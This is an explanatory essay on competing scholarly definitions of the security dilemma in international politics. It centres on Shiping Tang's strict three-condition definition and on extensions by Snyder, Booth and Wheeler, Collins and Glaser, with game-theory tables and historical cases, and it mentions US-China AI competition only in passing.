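# What counts as a security dilemma: competing definitions and the case of AI competition

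## What the security dilemma is and why its definition is disputed

The security dilemma is the idea in international politics that states wanting only to be safe can make one another less safe by arming. A common illustration is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain lived by trade and kept a navy large enough to hold the shipping lanes open. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that such a navy also menaced any country with a coast, overseas trade or colonies, and Germany had all of these. Germany then built a battle fleet. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, warned the king that if this fleet outgrew Britain's, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Each government could present its own fleet as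 protection but had reason to fear the other's.

Anarchy makes such fears hard to settle. In this literature, the word refers to the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their promises, rather than to disorder. Jervis observed that a person inside a country who fears burglars can bar the windows or move to a safer neighbourhood without worrying anyone but criminals. States have few precautions as harmless as that. They rely on self-help, meaning that each has to supply its own protection, and the forces that protect a state can usually attack its neighbours too.

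The security dilemma also depends on uncertainty about intentions. A government cannot be sure what another country's leaders intend, and even if it judges them correctly, they cannot bind their successors. So a state that arms for protection cannot prove that protection is all it wants, and a neighbour that wrongly trusts it may lose its independence. The neighbour therefore arms too, and the first state sees this as hostile and arms further. A self-reinforcing rise in tension like this is called a spiral.

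Foreign Policy's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* gives the version that most students meet: one state acts to make itself safer, other states become less safe and respond in kind, and the spiral leaves nobody better off. That summary leaves open what motives the states must have. Jervis, for example, judged the British complaint about the German fleet "half correct", because the fleet was an instrument against Britain. Scholars who routinely use the term would disagree about whether the naval rivalry was still a security dilemma if Germany wanted the fleet partly for coercion, and their differences go back to the people who introduced the idea.

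### Herz, Butterfield and Jervis

John Herz, a German-born American political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no "higher unity" above them fear attack, so they gather power. Their power makes others insecure, those others prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins. The English historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same idea in *History and Human Relations* (1951), calling it "Hobbesian fear". In his account, each side knows that it means no harm but cannot feel the fear it causes in the other, so it mistakes the other's precautions for malice. Jervis wrote in 1978 that many of the means by which a state pursues its own security "decrease the security of others".

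These three accounts sound alike but trace the dilemma to different sources. Herz traced it to a social arrangement, the lack of a common government, and expected to find it wherever that arrangement exists. Butterfield, who wrote as a Christian, ultimately traced the fear to human sinfulness, which people would carry into any political order. A world government would in principle remove Herz's dilemma but not Butterfield's. Herz was also more hopeful about ordinary diplomacy. Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion, as the British scholar Nicholas Wheeler recounts in *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*. Herz, however, believed that leaders who understood the dilemma could soften it.

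Butterfield and Herz also disagreed about how much of history the idea covers. Wheeler and Ken Booth, in an essay for H-Diplo's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), attribute to Butterfield the view that the dilemma is everywhere, while Herz made an exception for conflicts like the one with Nazi Germany, where ambition and not fear might drive the aggressor. Herz's exception is hard to reject, because a concept that covers every conflict cannot help anyone tell a frightened state from an ambitious one. But someone then has to decide which conflicts to exclude, and Herz's original formulation gives little help because it describes what insecure groups do to one another and leaves out what else they might want.

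Definitions also differ on whether the harm must be unintended. Butterfield's version requires that each side fail to grasp that it frightens the other. Herz's circle continues whether or not anyone grasps this. Jervis defined the dilemma by its effect and added only that a gain in security "often inadvertently" threatens others. Suppose a government knows that its new missiles will alarm a neighbour, regrets this, and builds them anyway because it feels unsafe without them. This case fits Jervis's wording and probably Herz's, but not Butterfield's.

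### How Jervis's usage shifted

Jervis did more than anyone to spread the concept of the security dilemma. Booth and Wheeler recall an American scholar who admitted at a conference to having thought Jervis invented it. Jervis also caused some of the later confusion by using the term in more than one sense.

Jervis (1976), in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, described what he called the spiral model, in which states assume the worst of one another, their efforts at security unintentionally generate a spiral, and leaders' rigid images of themselves and their opponents make it worse. He told Wheeler in a 2014 interview that in his mind the spiral model and the security dilemma were the same thing.

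Jervis defined the security dilemma more narrowly in 1978 than in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001). In 1978 he treated it as one of several difficulties of life under anarchy, and listed it separately from the fear that a state which is content today may become dissatisfied later. The 2001 article includes that fear in the dilemma's "core argument". It also describes the harm to others as "often unintended and unforeseen", which allows for harm that a state foresees. Yet when Jervis judges Soviet conduct in the same article, he asks whether it was "purely defensive", a much stricter test.

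He also introduced a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but changes in technology, shifts in power or their own high standards for safety prevent a settlement. For example, if two states each feel safe only with the larger army, goodwill cannot make both feel safe. Booth and Wheeler doubt that this is a security dilemma at all.

A writer who cites Jervis on the security dilemma can therefore mean a process, an effect or a test of motives. Even close readers were confused. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls reading the 2001 article three or four times before realising that Jervis was denying that the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. When they met, Gavin asked him what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not.

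### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate fear from greed as motives for arming. In a simple model, two states can each cooperate, by not arming, or defect, by arming. The numbers below show how much each state values each outcome, with the row state's value first.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. A group of hunters will catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off after a rabbit, and then the others get nothing.

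| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A state in this game does best by matching the other. If the other holds back, holding back is worth 2 and arming only 1. If the other arms, arming is worth 0 and holding back −1. Both matched outcomes are therefore stable, including the one in which both states arm and regret it. Neither state gains by arming when the other holds back, so the only reason to arm is the fear that the other will. Jervis noted that talking about this fear can make it worse, because a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them reason to expect that he will leave, and therefore reason to leave first.

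A hostile state values exploiting a cooperative neighbour at 2 and mutual cooperation at 1, the reverse of the values above. Two such states face a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Here each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the other shows restraint, and 0 instead of −1 if the other arms. Both states therefore arm and get 0, although both would prefer the 1 they would get from mutual restraint. In a single round, reassurance is useless because neither state's choice depends on doubt about the other. Jervis argued that if the game goes on indefinitely, cooperation becomes possible again and the analysis comes to resemble that of the stag hunt.

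Both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt have been used to model the security dilemma. A 2006 review of Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* notes that analyses of cooperation under anarchy usually assume the prisoner's dilemma, which is an awkward choice if the parties are supposed to want only safety. As Jervis wrote, players of the prisoner's dilemma have offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect, and the stag hunt seems to better represent two security seekers, states that want to keep what they have. But Jervis drew on both games and also described the security dilemma as a difficulty that the stag hunt lacks. Kydd's account starts from a state that does not know which kind of partner it faces, and he treats trust as a probability.

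A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how easily officials confuse the two games. It discussed whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain built alone, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. The memorandum recommended building but omitted the case in which neither side built, which Jervis remarked strongly biased the analysis. That case is also what distinguishes the two tables. Without knowing whether Britain preferred mutual restraint to building alone, nobody could tell whether it wanted the railway out of fear or ambition.

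The −1 is the loss a state suffers when it cooperates and the other state defects. Jervis thought this loss drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else, and its size varies from state to state. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs. Jervis said the dilemma was acute for Austria but not for Britain, although both lived under the same anarchy.

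### Why the label matters

Calling a conflict a security dilemma suggests that it was avoidable. Jervis described this diagnosis as a "no fault" argument, in which leaders may have erred but were neither wicked nor even unreasonable, and could have escaped much of the conflict if they had understood each other's motives better. The diagnosis also affects policy, because a state facing a fearful rival should show that it means no harm. When the rival is ambitious, concessions may encourage it to demand more, so deterrence is safer. Jervis built his deterrence model around this second situation, as the counterpart to the spiral model.

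In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis asked whether countries such as North Korea and Iran seek nuclear weapons to extend their regional influence, which the United States had pledged to resist, or to protect themselves from American threats, a goal Washington could accept. Foreign Policy makes a similar point about NATO, whose officials call the alliance purely defensive and treat Russian fears as myths. Russia may have grounds for fear even if those officials are right about their own intentions. The same question about motives arises when people describe the competition between the United States and China over AI as a security dilemma.

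Scholars disagree about how often reassurance can work. Offensive realists hold that states cannot know one another's motives and must therefore compete for power even if they want only safety. Defensive realists hold that a state can reveal its motives through its military posture. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* places this argument at the centre of the debate between the two schools. Charles Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, stresses that although anarchy is constant, the dilemma's severity varies with whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether the weapons for each look different. That leaves room for reassurance in some periods and very little in others. Jervis's deep security dilemma leaves almost none, so whether calling a rivalry a security dilemma implies that reassurance can work depends on the definition.

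### Where the definitions part

Shiping Tang, whose definition is the strictest of those in wide use, says that a security dilemma requires both sides to be benign. On his view, the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany would not count if the German fleet was meant for coercion, however frightened the British were. The textbook definition has no such requirement and would still count the rivalry.

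Scholars disagree about whose viewpoint should determine whether a situation is a security dilemma. In his study of the Cold War, Jervis directed scholars to the archives to look for motives, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, take the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who must interpret the other side's moves and then respond to them without access to those archives. The two viewpoints can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. Herz used Nazi Germany to show the limits of the concept, whereas Booth and Wheeler use the British government of the mid-1930s, which was unsure what the new regime in Berlin wanted, to show what it is like to be in a security dilemma.

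Scholars disagree about whether the security dilemma is a cause or an outcome. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky write of a "security dilemma or spiral model", treating the two as one thing, and Jervis would have agreed. For Glaser, the dilemma explains the spiral. Booth and Wheeler call the outcome the security paradox and complain that many people confuse it with the dilemma behind it. An arms race between two frightened states is enough to establish a dilemma if the dilemma is the spiral itself. But if the dilemma is the condition behind the spiral, it can persist for years between states that manage it well, and an arms race is weak evidence of one, since two ambitious states would also race.

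## Shiping Tang's strict definition

Shiping Tang, a political scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, set out the strict definition in *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis* (*Security Studies*, 2009). To build it, according to de Jonge's Leiden University thesis, *On Unintended Consequences; When Defensive Realism Leads to a Tragic Reality* (2019), Tang identified six propositions in Butterfield and six in Herz, and combined them with Jervis's work into what he called the BHJ formulation. The two lists overlap considerably, and both include uncertainty, fear and tragic results. Where they conflict, Tang mostly followed Herz. He traced the dilemma to anarchy instead of human sinfulness, and he did not accept Butterfield's suggestion that it might underlie all human conflict. He kept Butterfield's idea that nobody intends the harm.

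The result has eight aspects:

1. Anarchy is the ultimate source of the dilemma.
2. Under anarchy, states cannot be certain of one another's present or future intentions, so they tend to fear one another.
3. The dilemma arises unintentionally. It can exist only between two defensive realist states, which is Tang's label for states that do not intentionally threaten others.
4. Uncertainty and fear lead these states to accumulate power for defence, and that power inevitably includes some ability to attack.
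5. The process feeds on itself and often produces spirals, such as arms races and worsening relations, that neither side wanted.
6. Some of the steps that states take for their security defeat their own purpose, leaving a state with more power but less safety.
7. The process can end in tragedy, such as a war that both sides could have avoided.
8. Material and psychological factors make the dilemma milder or more severe.

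### Why only three aspects are essential

Tang holds that a situation needs just three things to be a security dilemma: anarchy, no malign intentions on either side, and some accumulation of power. He does not list uncertainty and fear separately because he treats them as consequences of anarchy.

Removing each of these three in turn helps show why Tang chose them. Two provinces of a well-governed country may dislike each other, but neither needs an army against the other because a central government protects both. (Tang allows that anarchy can also appear inside a country when its central authority collapses.) If one of two states intends to attack, the other is right to fear it and is arming against a real threat, so the conflict is no longer a tragedy between states that mean each other no harm. And if neither state has any force that could reach the other, they have little to fear even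 if they doubt each other's intentions.

Under Tang's definition, a security dilemma can exist without a spiral, self-defeating measures or war, so a dilemma that two states manage well is still a dilemma. Tang treats all three as outcomes, and a definition that included them would confuse a condition with what sometimes follows from it. Mitchell (2019), in *The Cycle of Insecurity*, instead makes an escalating, self-perpetuating dynamic one of three parts of a framework for analysing the conflict in Northern Ireland. This is easier to apply, because an outsider can usually see whether a conflict is escalating, whereas Tang's definition requires knowing what the leaders intend.

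Tang's *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* (2010) also distinguishes the security dilemma, which is a phenomenon, from security dilemma theory, which is the body of knowledge about the phenomenon's causes, regulators and consequences. Scholars can therefore agree that two states are in a security dilemma but disagree about why it is so severe.

### What makes an intention malign

The condition about malign intentions excludes most cases. It is easy to misread because Tang distinguishes intentions from motives. A motive is a preference about goals, such as safety or power. An intention is a preference about strategies, meaning what a state is prepared to do to reach its goals. Tang accepts that all states want power, but counts a state as malign only if it seeks power by intentionally threatening others.

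Tang calls expansion a signature of malign intentions, even when fear motivates it, so he rejects the phrases "security-driven expansion" and "defensive expansion." He argues that if fear could excuse conquest, there would be no fundamental difference between benign and malign states. Suppose two governments both fear invasion through the same mountain pass. If one fortifies its own end of the pass and the other seizes the pass and the province behind it, only the first is benign by Tang's test, even if their motives are identical.

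Tang's test is stricter than asking whether both sides are security seekers. A state that wants only to keep what it has can still fail the test because of how it tries to keep it. Jervis's example of Austria after the Napoleonic Wars may be such a case. If Austria deliberately threatened its neighbours' security by interfering in their affairs, Tang would have to say that it had no security dilemma with them, however acute Jervis thought its dilemma was. Some scholars have proposed labels that extend the concept to aggressors motivated by fear, but Tang rejects them.

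In another respect, Tang's test is more lenient than Butterfield's, which excludes a government that builds missiles knowing they will alarm a neighbour. Such a government can meet Tang's conditions, because it can foresee the neighbour's fear without intending to threaten it.

Under Tang's definition, the threat that starts the process must be unintentional, not just its result. Tang points out that Hitler wanted to win the Second World War and lost it, but nobody would infer from this that Germany's intentions were benign. Deterrence, which relies on deliberate threats, can also backfire.

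### From anarchy to war

In Tang's causal chain, anarchy generates uncertainty, uncertainty leads to fear, and fear leads to competition for power. This competition activates a dormant security dilemma, which can then lead to war through a spiral.

Suppose that two neighbouring states don't intend to attack each other, but each enlarges its army in case the other turns out to be aggressive. Before the build-up, the security dilemma between them was only potential. Now each state faces a larger army across the border, and the other's precaution looks like preparation for an attack. Both sides add more soldiers, relations worsen, and in a crisis one government may decide that waiting is too dangerous.

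"Dormant" is a slightly awkward word here. If a security dilemma requires some accumulation of power, it is hard to see how even a dormant one could exist before the states compete for power. The most likely way to reconcile the two claims is that ordinary peacetime forces are enough for a dormant dilemma, and a competitive build-up activates it. Even then, it is somewhat unclear how much power the third condition requires.

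None of the links is automatic. Tang calls anarchy a necessary and permissive condition for the dilemma, not its direct cause. This is sensible because all states live under anarchy but only some pairs of them race or fight, so something else must explain the difference. Tang also follows the tradition of discussing only two states at a time, and warns that a third party directly involved in the conflict would complicate the problem.

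The eighth aspect of Tang's definition concerns the dilemma's severity, which depends on factors he calls regulators. Geography is a regulator because a sea between two states gives each more time to see an attack coming, which makes the same uncertainty less frightening. Misperception is another, since leaders who exaggerate an opponent's hostility make a dilemma worse. Correcting their errors would not end it, however, because even a perfectly fair-minded leader would lack proof of what the other side intends.

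Tang carefully distinguishes regulators from causes. In the 2010 article, he objects to the verbs in the political scientist Stuart Kaufman's papers on ethnic war. Where Kaufman writes that some factor creates or provokes a security dilemma, Tang thinks "exacerbate", "aggravate" or "harden" would usually be right. The distinction has consequences for policy. Someone who believes that misperception creates the dilemma will expect better information to end it. If they believe instead that misperception aggravates it, they will expect better information to help but will still want other safeguards.

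Tang also disagrees with Jervis and Glaser about how the offence-defence balance affects the dilemma's severity. They think the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage, but Tang calls this balance a "theoretical hoax" that holds little value. His definition does not depend on this view, so a reader could accept its three conditions and still agree with Glaser about what makes a dilemma severe.

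The chain ends with outcomes, which Tang treats more carefully than many summaries of the security dilemma do. In his account, only some self-help measures are self-defeating, and others make a state safer even in a security dilemma. A government in a security dilemma therefore has no general reason to stop arming, but it does have reason to ask which of its weapons frighten its neighbour more than they protect the country.

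### Why a spiral is not proof of a dilemma

On Tang's account, any security dilemma can produce a spiral, but spirals can also have other causes. Two defensive realist states may drive each other into an arms race through fear. Two states will also arm against each other if one plans to expand and the other resists, or if both plan to expand. Military budgets would rise in all three cases, so an observer could not tell the cases apart from the budgets alone.

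Tang regards the early Cold War as a classic spiral but not a security dilemma, because he judges Stalin's Soviet Union to have been malign. Here he is correcting Jervis, who had equated spirals with security dilemmas and is one of the theorists whose work Tang is trying to synthesise.

Tang also disagrees with Glaser, whose *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the dilemma as the "rational foundation" of the spiral model. Tang thinks the spiral model is broader than the dilemma. If the model covers any rise in tension that feeds on itself, a dilemma between benign states cannot be its foundation, because many spirals involve no such dilemma. But Glaser means a narrower model, which describes states seeking only security. On that reading, Tang and Glaser are partly arguing about what "spiral model" should cover, and they could agree about what happens between two frightened states.

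The difference between the security dilemma and the spiral matters more when a relationship changes over time. Tang places the two on a continuum. Two benign states may begin in a mild dilemma, arm, and make the dilemma more severe. Eventually one government may conclude that defence is hopeless and that it must expand or attack to survive. It still wants security, but it now prefers an offensive strategy to a defensive one. In Tang's terms it has become an offensive realist state, which intentionally threatens others, so the security dilemma has ended, although the spiral may continue and become more violent.

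Under Tang's definition, a security dilemma ends just as its worst consequences arrive. One of his three essential conditions is that neither side has malign intentions, and this no longer holds once one side develops them. There is also a practical reason to draw the line there. Before the change, each side could have gained from learning the truth about the other, but afterwards a state that learned its neighbour was dangerous would be right to arm.

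Tang says elsewhere that a genuine security dilemma generally does not lead states to war. This can be reconciled with the seventh aspect of the definition and the last link in the chain if war usually comes only after one state's intentions change. The dilemma makes two states so afraid that one of them turns to aggression, which ends the dilemma and then leads to war. A historian who looks only at the final weeks before the war would find an aggressor and might wrongly conclude that the security dilemma had nothing to do with it.

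### Schweller's objection and the shared water supply

If both sides have to be benign, it is not obvious why they would ever come into conflict. Randall Schweller, an American political scientist, raised this objection in a 1996 article subtitled *What Security Dilemma?* He argued that if all states wanted only to survive, none would have a reason to attack or a real reason to feel threatened, so they could fight only by mistake. In his view, states arm because of real aggressors, and an aggressor's neighbours do not face a dilemma when they defend themselves. If he is right, the security dilemma is either a misunderstanding that better information would clear up or a misleading name for ordinary aggression.

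Tang's reply separates conflicts of interest that exist objectively from those the states believe exist. Either can occur without the other, so there are four combinations. For example, two states might share a river that supplies 100 units of water a year. In a wet region, each state needs 40 units, so there is enough for both. In a dry region, each needs 60, so they are 20 units short.

| | Both believe there is enough | Both believe there is too little |
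|---|---|---|
| **Each needs 40 (enough water)** | No conflict over water | Illusory conflict |
| **Each needs 60 (too little water)** | Unnoticed conflict | Recognised conflict |

Schweller's argument fits the illusory conflict best. Each state has plenty of water but believes it does not, perhaps because a hydrologist has overestimated future demand. Each posts troops near its own pumping stations and sees the other's troops as a threat to the supply. A good survey of the river would end the quarrel. The economist Kenneth Boulding called this kind of situation illusory incompatibility in 1959. Tang accepts that it is a classic security dilemma, even though it rests on a mistake, so long as neither state has malign intentions.

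The recognised conflict is a harder case for Schweller. The two states are right that their interests conflict, because 100 units of water cannot meet a need for 120, but neither has to be malign. They might ration the water, pay farmers to plant other crops or build a desalination plant, while each guards its own pumps in case the other loses patience. Each would have good reason to worry about the other's guards. All three of Tang's conditions would hold even though the conflict of interest was real. If one state prepared to seize the headwaters, that decision, rather than the shortage, would end the dilemma, because the shortage had been there all along.

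In the two remaining cases, water gives the states no reason to fear each other. If there is enough water and both know it, they could still be in a security dilemma over something else, such as the tanks on their border. If there is too little and neither has noticed, they are at peace over water until the reservoir falls. An observer can't tell from either case whether the states are benign, and this is the useful part of Tang's reply. His definition depends on whether either state is willing to threaten the other, which is a separate question from whether their interests conflict.

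The reply refutes the claim that benign states can quarrel only through error, but it is less successful against the narrower claim that they can go to *war* only through error. If the two states in the dry region remain benign, neither will deliberately attack the other, so a war between them would have to start with an accident or a false alarm. Tang more or less concedes this when he says that genuine dilemmas generally do not lead to war. He can still say that fear under anarchy differs from an ordinary mistake. A state that arms against a neighbour which later proves harmless was wrong about the neighbour, but it may have judged the odds correctly, just as it can be sensible to insure a house that never burns down.

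### Applying the definition

Applying the definition requires finding out whether two governments have malign intentions. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that great powers cannot reach confident conclusions about one another's intentions. It describes intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term, which is close to Tang's usage. Such plans are private, and if the governments most affected cannot determine them with their intelligence services, academics are unlikely to do better.

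When Tang discusses leaders who may secretly hate another group, he grants that it is hard to know what a leader really thinks at the time, but says this has no bearing on whether a security dilemma exists. He is right that a thing can exist without anyone being able to detect it. His own definition even requires that states in a security dilemma be unsure whether they are in one, because two benign states that could read each other's intentions perfectly would have no reason to be afraid.

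Tang offers two ways to read another state's present intentions. An observer can watch how the state treats other countries, or can try reassurance, which means signalling one's own benign intentions and judging the other state by its reaction. But a state may treat its weak neighbours gently because it wants nothing from them, and have different plans for a rival. Reassurance takes time and puts the state attempting it at some risk, and a patient aggressor might respond warmly for a few years. Tang left the problem of reading future intentions for another work, although fear of what a neighbour may become is part of his own account of why states arm.

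It is also hard to say when a state's intentions have changed. Jervis's deep security dilemma, in which neither side wants to expand but no settlement would make both feel safe, lies close to the point on Tang's continuum where the dilemma gives way to a spiral between hostile states. Governments seldom cross that point at a single identifiable moment. Suppose a general staff draws up a plan to attack if the rival deploys a certain weapon. The government's strategy is not yet aggressive, but it would become so under stated conditions. Tang defines intentions as preferences over strategies, which does not settle whether that government is already malign. Counting every conditional threat as malign would be too strict, since it would include a promise to retaliate against an invader and so condemn nearly every armed state, but counting none would excuse a government that was merely waiting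 for a pretext.

De Jonge, who thought nobody had yet tested Tang's analysis in practice, applied it to the Cold War and to the tensions between China and Japan. De Jonge found that the model explains a great deal but cannot adequately assess a contemporary conflict, because some of the necessary information is unknowable, and recommended it as a framework for examining a situation from several angles. This is one student's thesis on two cases, but the result is what one would expect from the definition, since historians can read much of what Soviet and American leaders told their colleagues in private but cannot yet do that for the governments in Beijing and Tokyo.

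Tang's definition can be applied mainly in hindsight, but governments have to choose a policy before the archives open. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, considers that choice harder when the rival is insecure than when it is greedy, meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than security. A government cannot use Tang's definition to determine which kind of rival it faces.

The definition is still useful before then, because it is easier to show that a case doesn't meet it than that one does. If a state annexes a neighbour's territory, that is strong evidence of malign intentions, and an observer can immediately say that the two are probably not in a security dilemma. Good behaviour can't prove benign intentions, because a cautious aggressor would also behave well. In a current rivalry, Tang's criteria can therefore often rule out a security dilemma, but otherwise they can only make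 one more or less likely.

### The claim that dilemmas were rare before 1945

Tang believes that genuine security dilemmas were rare before 1945. He argues in *Social evolution of international politics* (2010) that international politics evolved from an offensive realist world, in which states routinely sought safety through conquest, into a defensive realist one. The publisher's summary of his book *The Social Evolution of International Politics* dates that transformation to the years from 1648 to 1945. In his account, conquest led to its own decline. As strong states absorbed weak ones, the survivors became larger and harder to defeat, governments learned that expansion was seldom worthwhile, and respect for sovereignty spread. Until this process was complete, most pairs of powerful states included at least one that was willing to threaten the other deliberately, which rules out a security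 dilemma under Tang's definition.

If Tang is right, many of the stock examples of the security dilemma do not qualify, possibly including the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany. That would be a large loss, but it does not count against his claim, because Butterfield and Herz may have chosen poor examples of a real phenomenon. A better reason for caution is that the claim follows partly from his definition. If expansion counts as a sign of malign intentions whatever its motive, an age of frequent conquest will almost automatically contain few security dilemmas. The claim also describes whole centuries, so it cannot settle a particular case. Two cautious powers could have faced each other in 1890 while their neighbours were conquering territory.

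Rosato (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. He reviews the historical record from 1871 to 1990, which includes Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union. Unless those governments were benign, a dilemma that every great power always faces cannot require benign intentions on both sides. Rosato and Tang could therefore agree on every fact about a rivalry in the 1930s and still disagree about whether it was a security dilemma.

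## Proposed extensions to aggressive states, ethnic groups and cyber operations

Tang's three conditions exclude many conflicts that people call security dilemmas, and other scholars have defined the concept more broadly. Some drop the condition that neither side has malign intentions. Others keep the reasoning but apply it to ethnic groups or computer networks instead of states and armies. Most of these proposals predate Tang's definition, which he developed partly to reject them.

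### Expansion that makes a state less safe

Jack Snyder, an American political scientist, described an "imperialist's security dilemma" in a 1985 essay on the origins of the First World War. An imperialist state wants to expand, preferably without fighting a major war. Its expansion alarms its neighbours, who arm and form alliances. The state now has good reason to fear these powerful enemies, so it arms further or attacks before their coalition grows too strong.

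Louis XIV of France is a fairly clear example. He took Strasbourg in 1681 and Luxembourg in 1684, partly to make his frontier easier to defend. The Emperor, Spain and several German princes formed the League of Augsburg against him in 1686. Two years later, Louis feared that the Emperor, who was winning a war against the Ottomans, would soon turn west. He attacked first, expecting a short campaign, but the war lasted nine years.

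Louis's case resembles a security dilemma in two ways. The measures he took for his security made him less secure, and by 1688 his fear was genuine. But his neighbours correctly inferred from his seizures of territory that he would seize more. In the notes to *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, Tang describes Snyder's case as one between a malign state and a benign one, and says that Snyder was mistaken to call it a security dilemma.

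Snyder could reply that the imperialist and its neighbours may both prefer a compromise to war. This distinguishes the case from deadlock, in which both sides prefer competition to restraint and there is nothing to negotiate. Louis and his opponents agreed on a twenty-year truce in 1684, although it lasted only four years. The possibility of compromise is a good reason to keep Snyder's category, but a weaker reason to call it a security dilemma, since Louis could have avoided frightening his neighbours by not seizing their cities.

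### Making others insecure on purpose

In *The Security Dilemma*, Wheeler and Booth (1992) proposed a "deliberate security dilemma" alongside the usual inadvertent kind. In their definition, one state's military preparations "create an unresolvable uncertainty in the mind of another" about whether those preparations are defensive or offensive. This definition allows for a deliberate dilemma because the observer can be uncertain whatever the observed state actually intends.

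In one of the two versions of the deliberate dilemma, an aggressor tries to lull its intended victim into a false sense of security. Hitler's Germany signed a ten-year non-aggression declaration with Poland in January 1934 and invaded in September 1939. A Polish official in 1934 had to decide whether the declaration was sincere, and could be no more certain than if Germany had been honest.

Tang objects that Germany was malign, so Polish fears were not tragic, and Poland's only misfortune would have been not to have them. Wheeler and Booth can answer that the Polish government still had to choose between two risky policies, which is what "dilemma" ordinarily means. But under their own definition, a successful deception ends the dilemma, because the victim stops worrying and is no longer uncertain. This version therefore fits a victim who is still suspicious better than one who has been fooled.

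In the other version, a state that is content with the status quo deliberately threatens a rival to preserve it. In the 1980s the United States Navy planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines in their home waters if war broke out, and it publicised the strategy to make Moscow more cautious. The United States intended the Soviet navy to feel less safe, even though it was not trying to take anything from the Soviet Union. That intent is hard to reconcile with Tang's view that the threat must be unintentional.

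Alan Collins developed a related idea called the state-induced security dilemma. In this dilemma, a state, usually the strongest in its region, wants no more territory but believes that its own security depends on its neighbours being insecure. Paul Roe (2002), in *Misperception and ethnic conflict*, calls this condition "required insecurity". The standard example is the Soviet Union, which kept large armies in Eastern Europe after 1945 and invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep what it regarded as a protective buffer.

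The best argument for Collins's category is that neither of Jervis's two models covers it. As Roe points out, the spiral model does not fit a state that must harm others to reach its goal, and the deterrence model does not quite fit a state whose goal is safety rather than power. Tang would reply that the Soviet Union invaded Hungary on purpose, and that we cannot infer anything about its intentions from its failure to become safer as a result.

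Collins could answer that a state of this kind may still be open to reassurance, because it would stop threatening others if it found another way to be safe. Mikhail Gorbachev announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men. Relations with the West improved, and no one exploited the cut to attack. This is only one case, and Gorbachev also had economic reasons for the cut, but it suggests that a government facing such a state should keep offering reassurance, even if Tang is right not to call the situation a security dilemma.

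### Greedy states that are also afraid

Snyder and Collins both describe states that are not simply frightened or ambitious. Glaser's extension centres on this point. In a 1992 article, he classified states by two separate traits, whether they are greedy and whether they are insecure, which gives four types. In his usage, an insecure state believes that the other side's forces threaten its ability to defend what it has, while a secure state understands that those forces would be used only in response to an attack.

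| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Not greedy** | Little reason to compete | Reassurance is the main need |
| **Greedy** | Deterrence is the main need | Deterrence is needed but may add to the danger |

A simple calculation shows why the bottom right-hand corner is the most difficult. Suppose a state will seize a province if the benefits exceed the cost of the war. A greedy state values the province at 3 for its own sake, plus its value as a buffer, which depends on how afraid the state is. At first the buffer is worth 1 and the war would cost 5. The total benefit to a state that is both greedy and insecure is 4, so it does not seize the province.

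The defender now buys weapons that raise the cost of war to 6. If the weapons are useful only for defence, the benefit of invading remains 4 and deterrence improves. If they could also be used to attack, fear may raise the value of the buffer to 4. The total benefit is then 7, which exceeds the cost, so the state invades. A state that was greedy but secure would be deterred because its benefit would be only 3, and so would a state that was insecure but not greedy, because its benefit would be only 4. The weapons meant to prevent an attack therefore cause one only when the state is both greedy and insecure.

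In the essay already mentioned, Glaser suggests that Russia may be such a state. On this reading, Russia had aggressive aims toward Ukraine well before NATO moved towards including it, and NATO's expected expansion then made Russia feel insecure and more likely to act on those aims. Glaser thinks the West probably had no good way to prevent the invasion. Abandoning expansion might have delayed it, while admitting Ukraine would have reduced Russian security. NATO instead raised the prospect of membership without granting it, which may have frightened Russia but not deterred it.

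The dilemma is weaker for a mixed state because reassurance can remove only part of its reason to invade. In the example, perfect reassurance would reduce the value of the buffer to zero but leave the 3 unchanged, and the state would still invade if it expected small enough losses from war. Two mixed states could also frighten each other, adding some unnecessary fear to a conflict that would exist without it.

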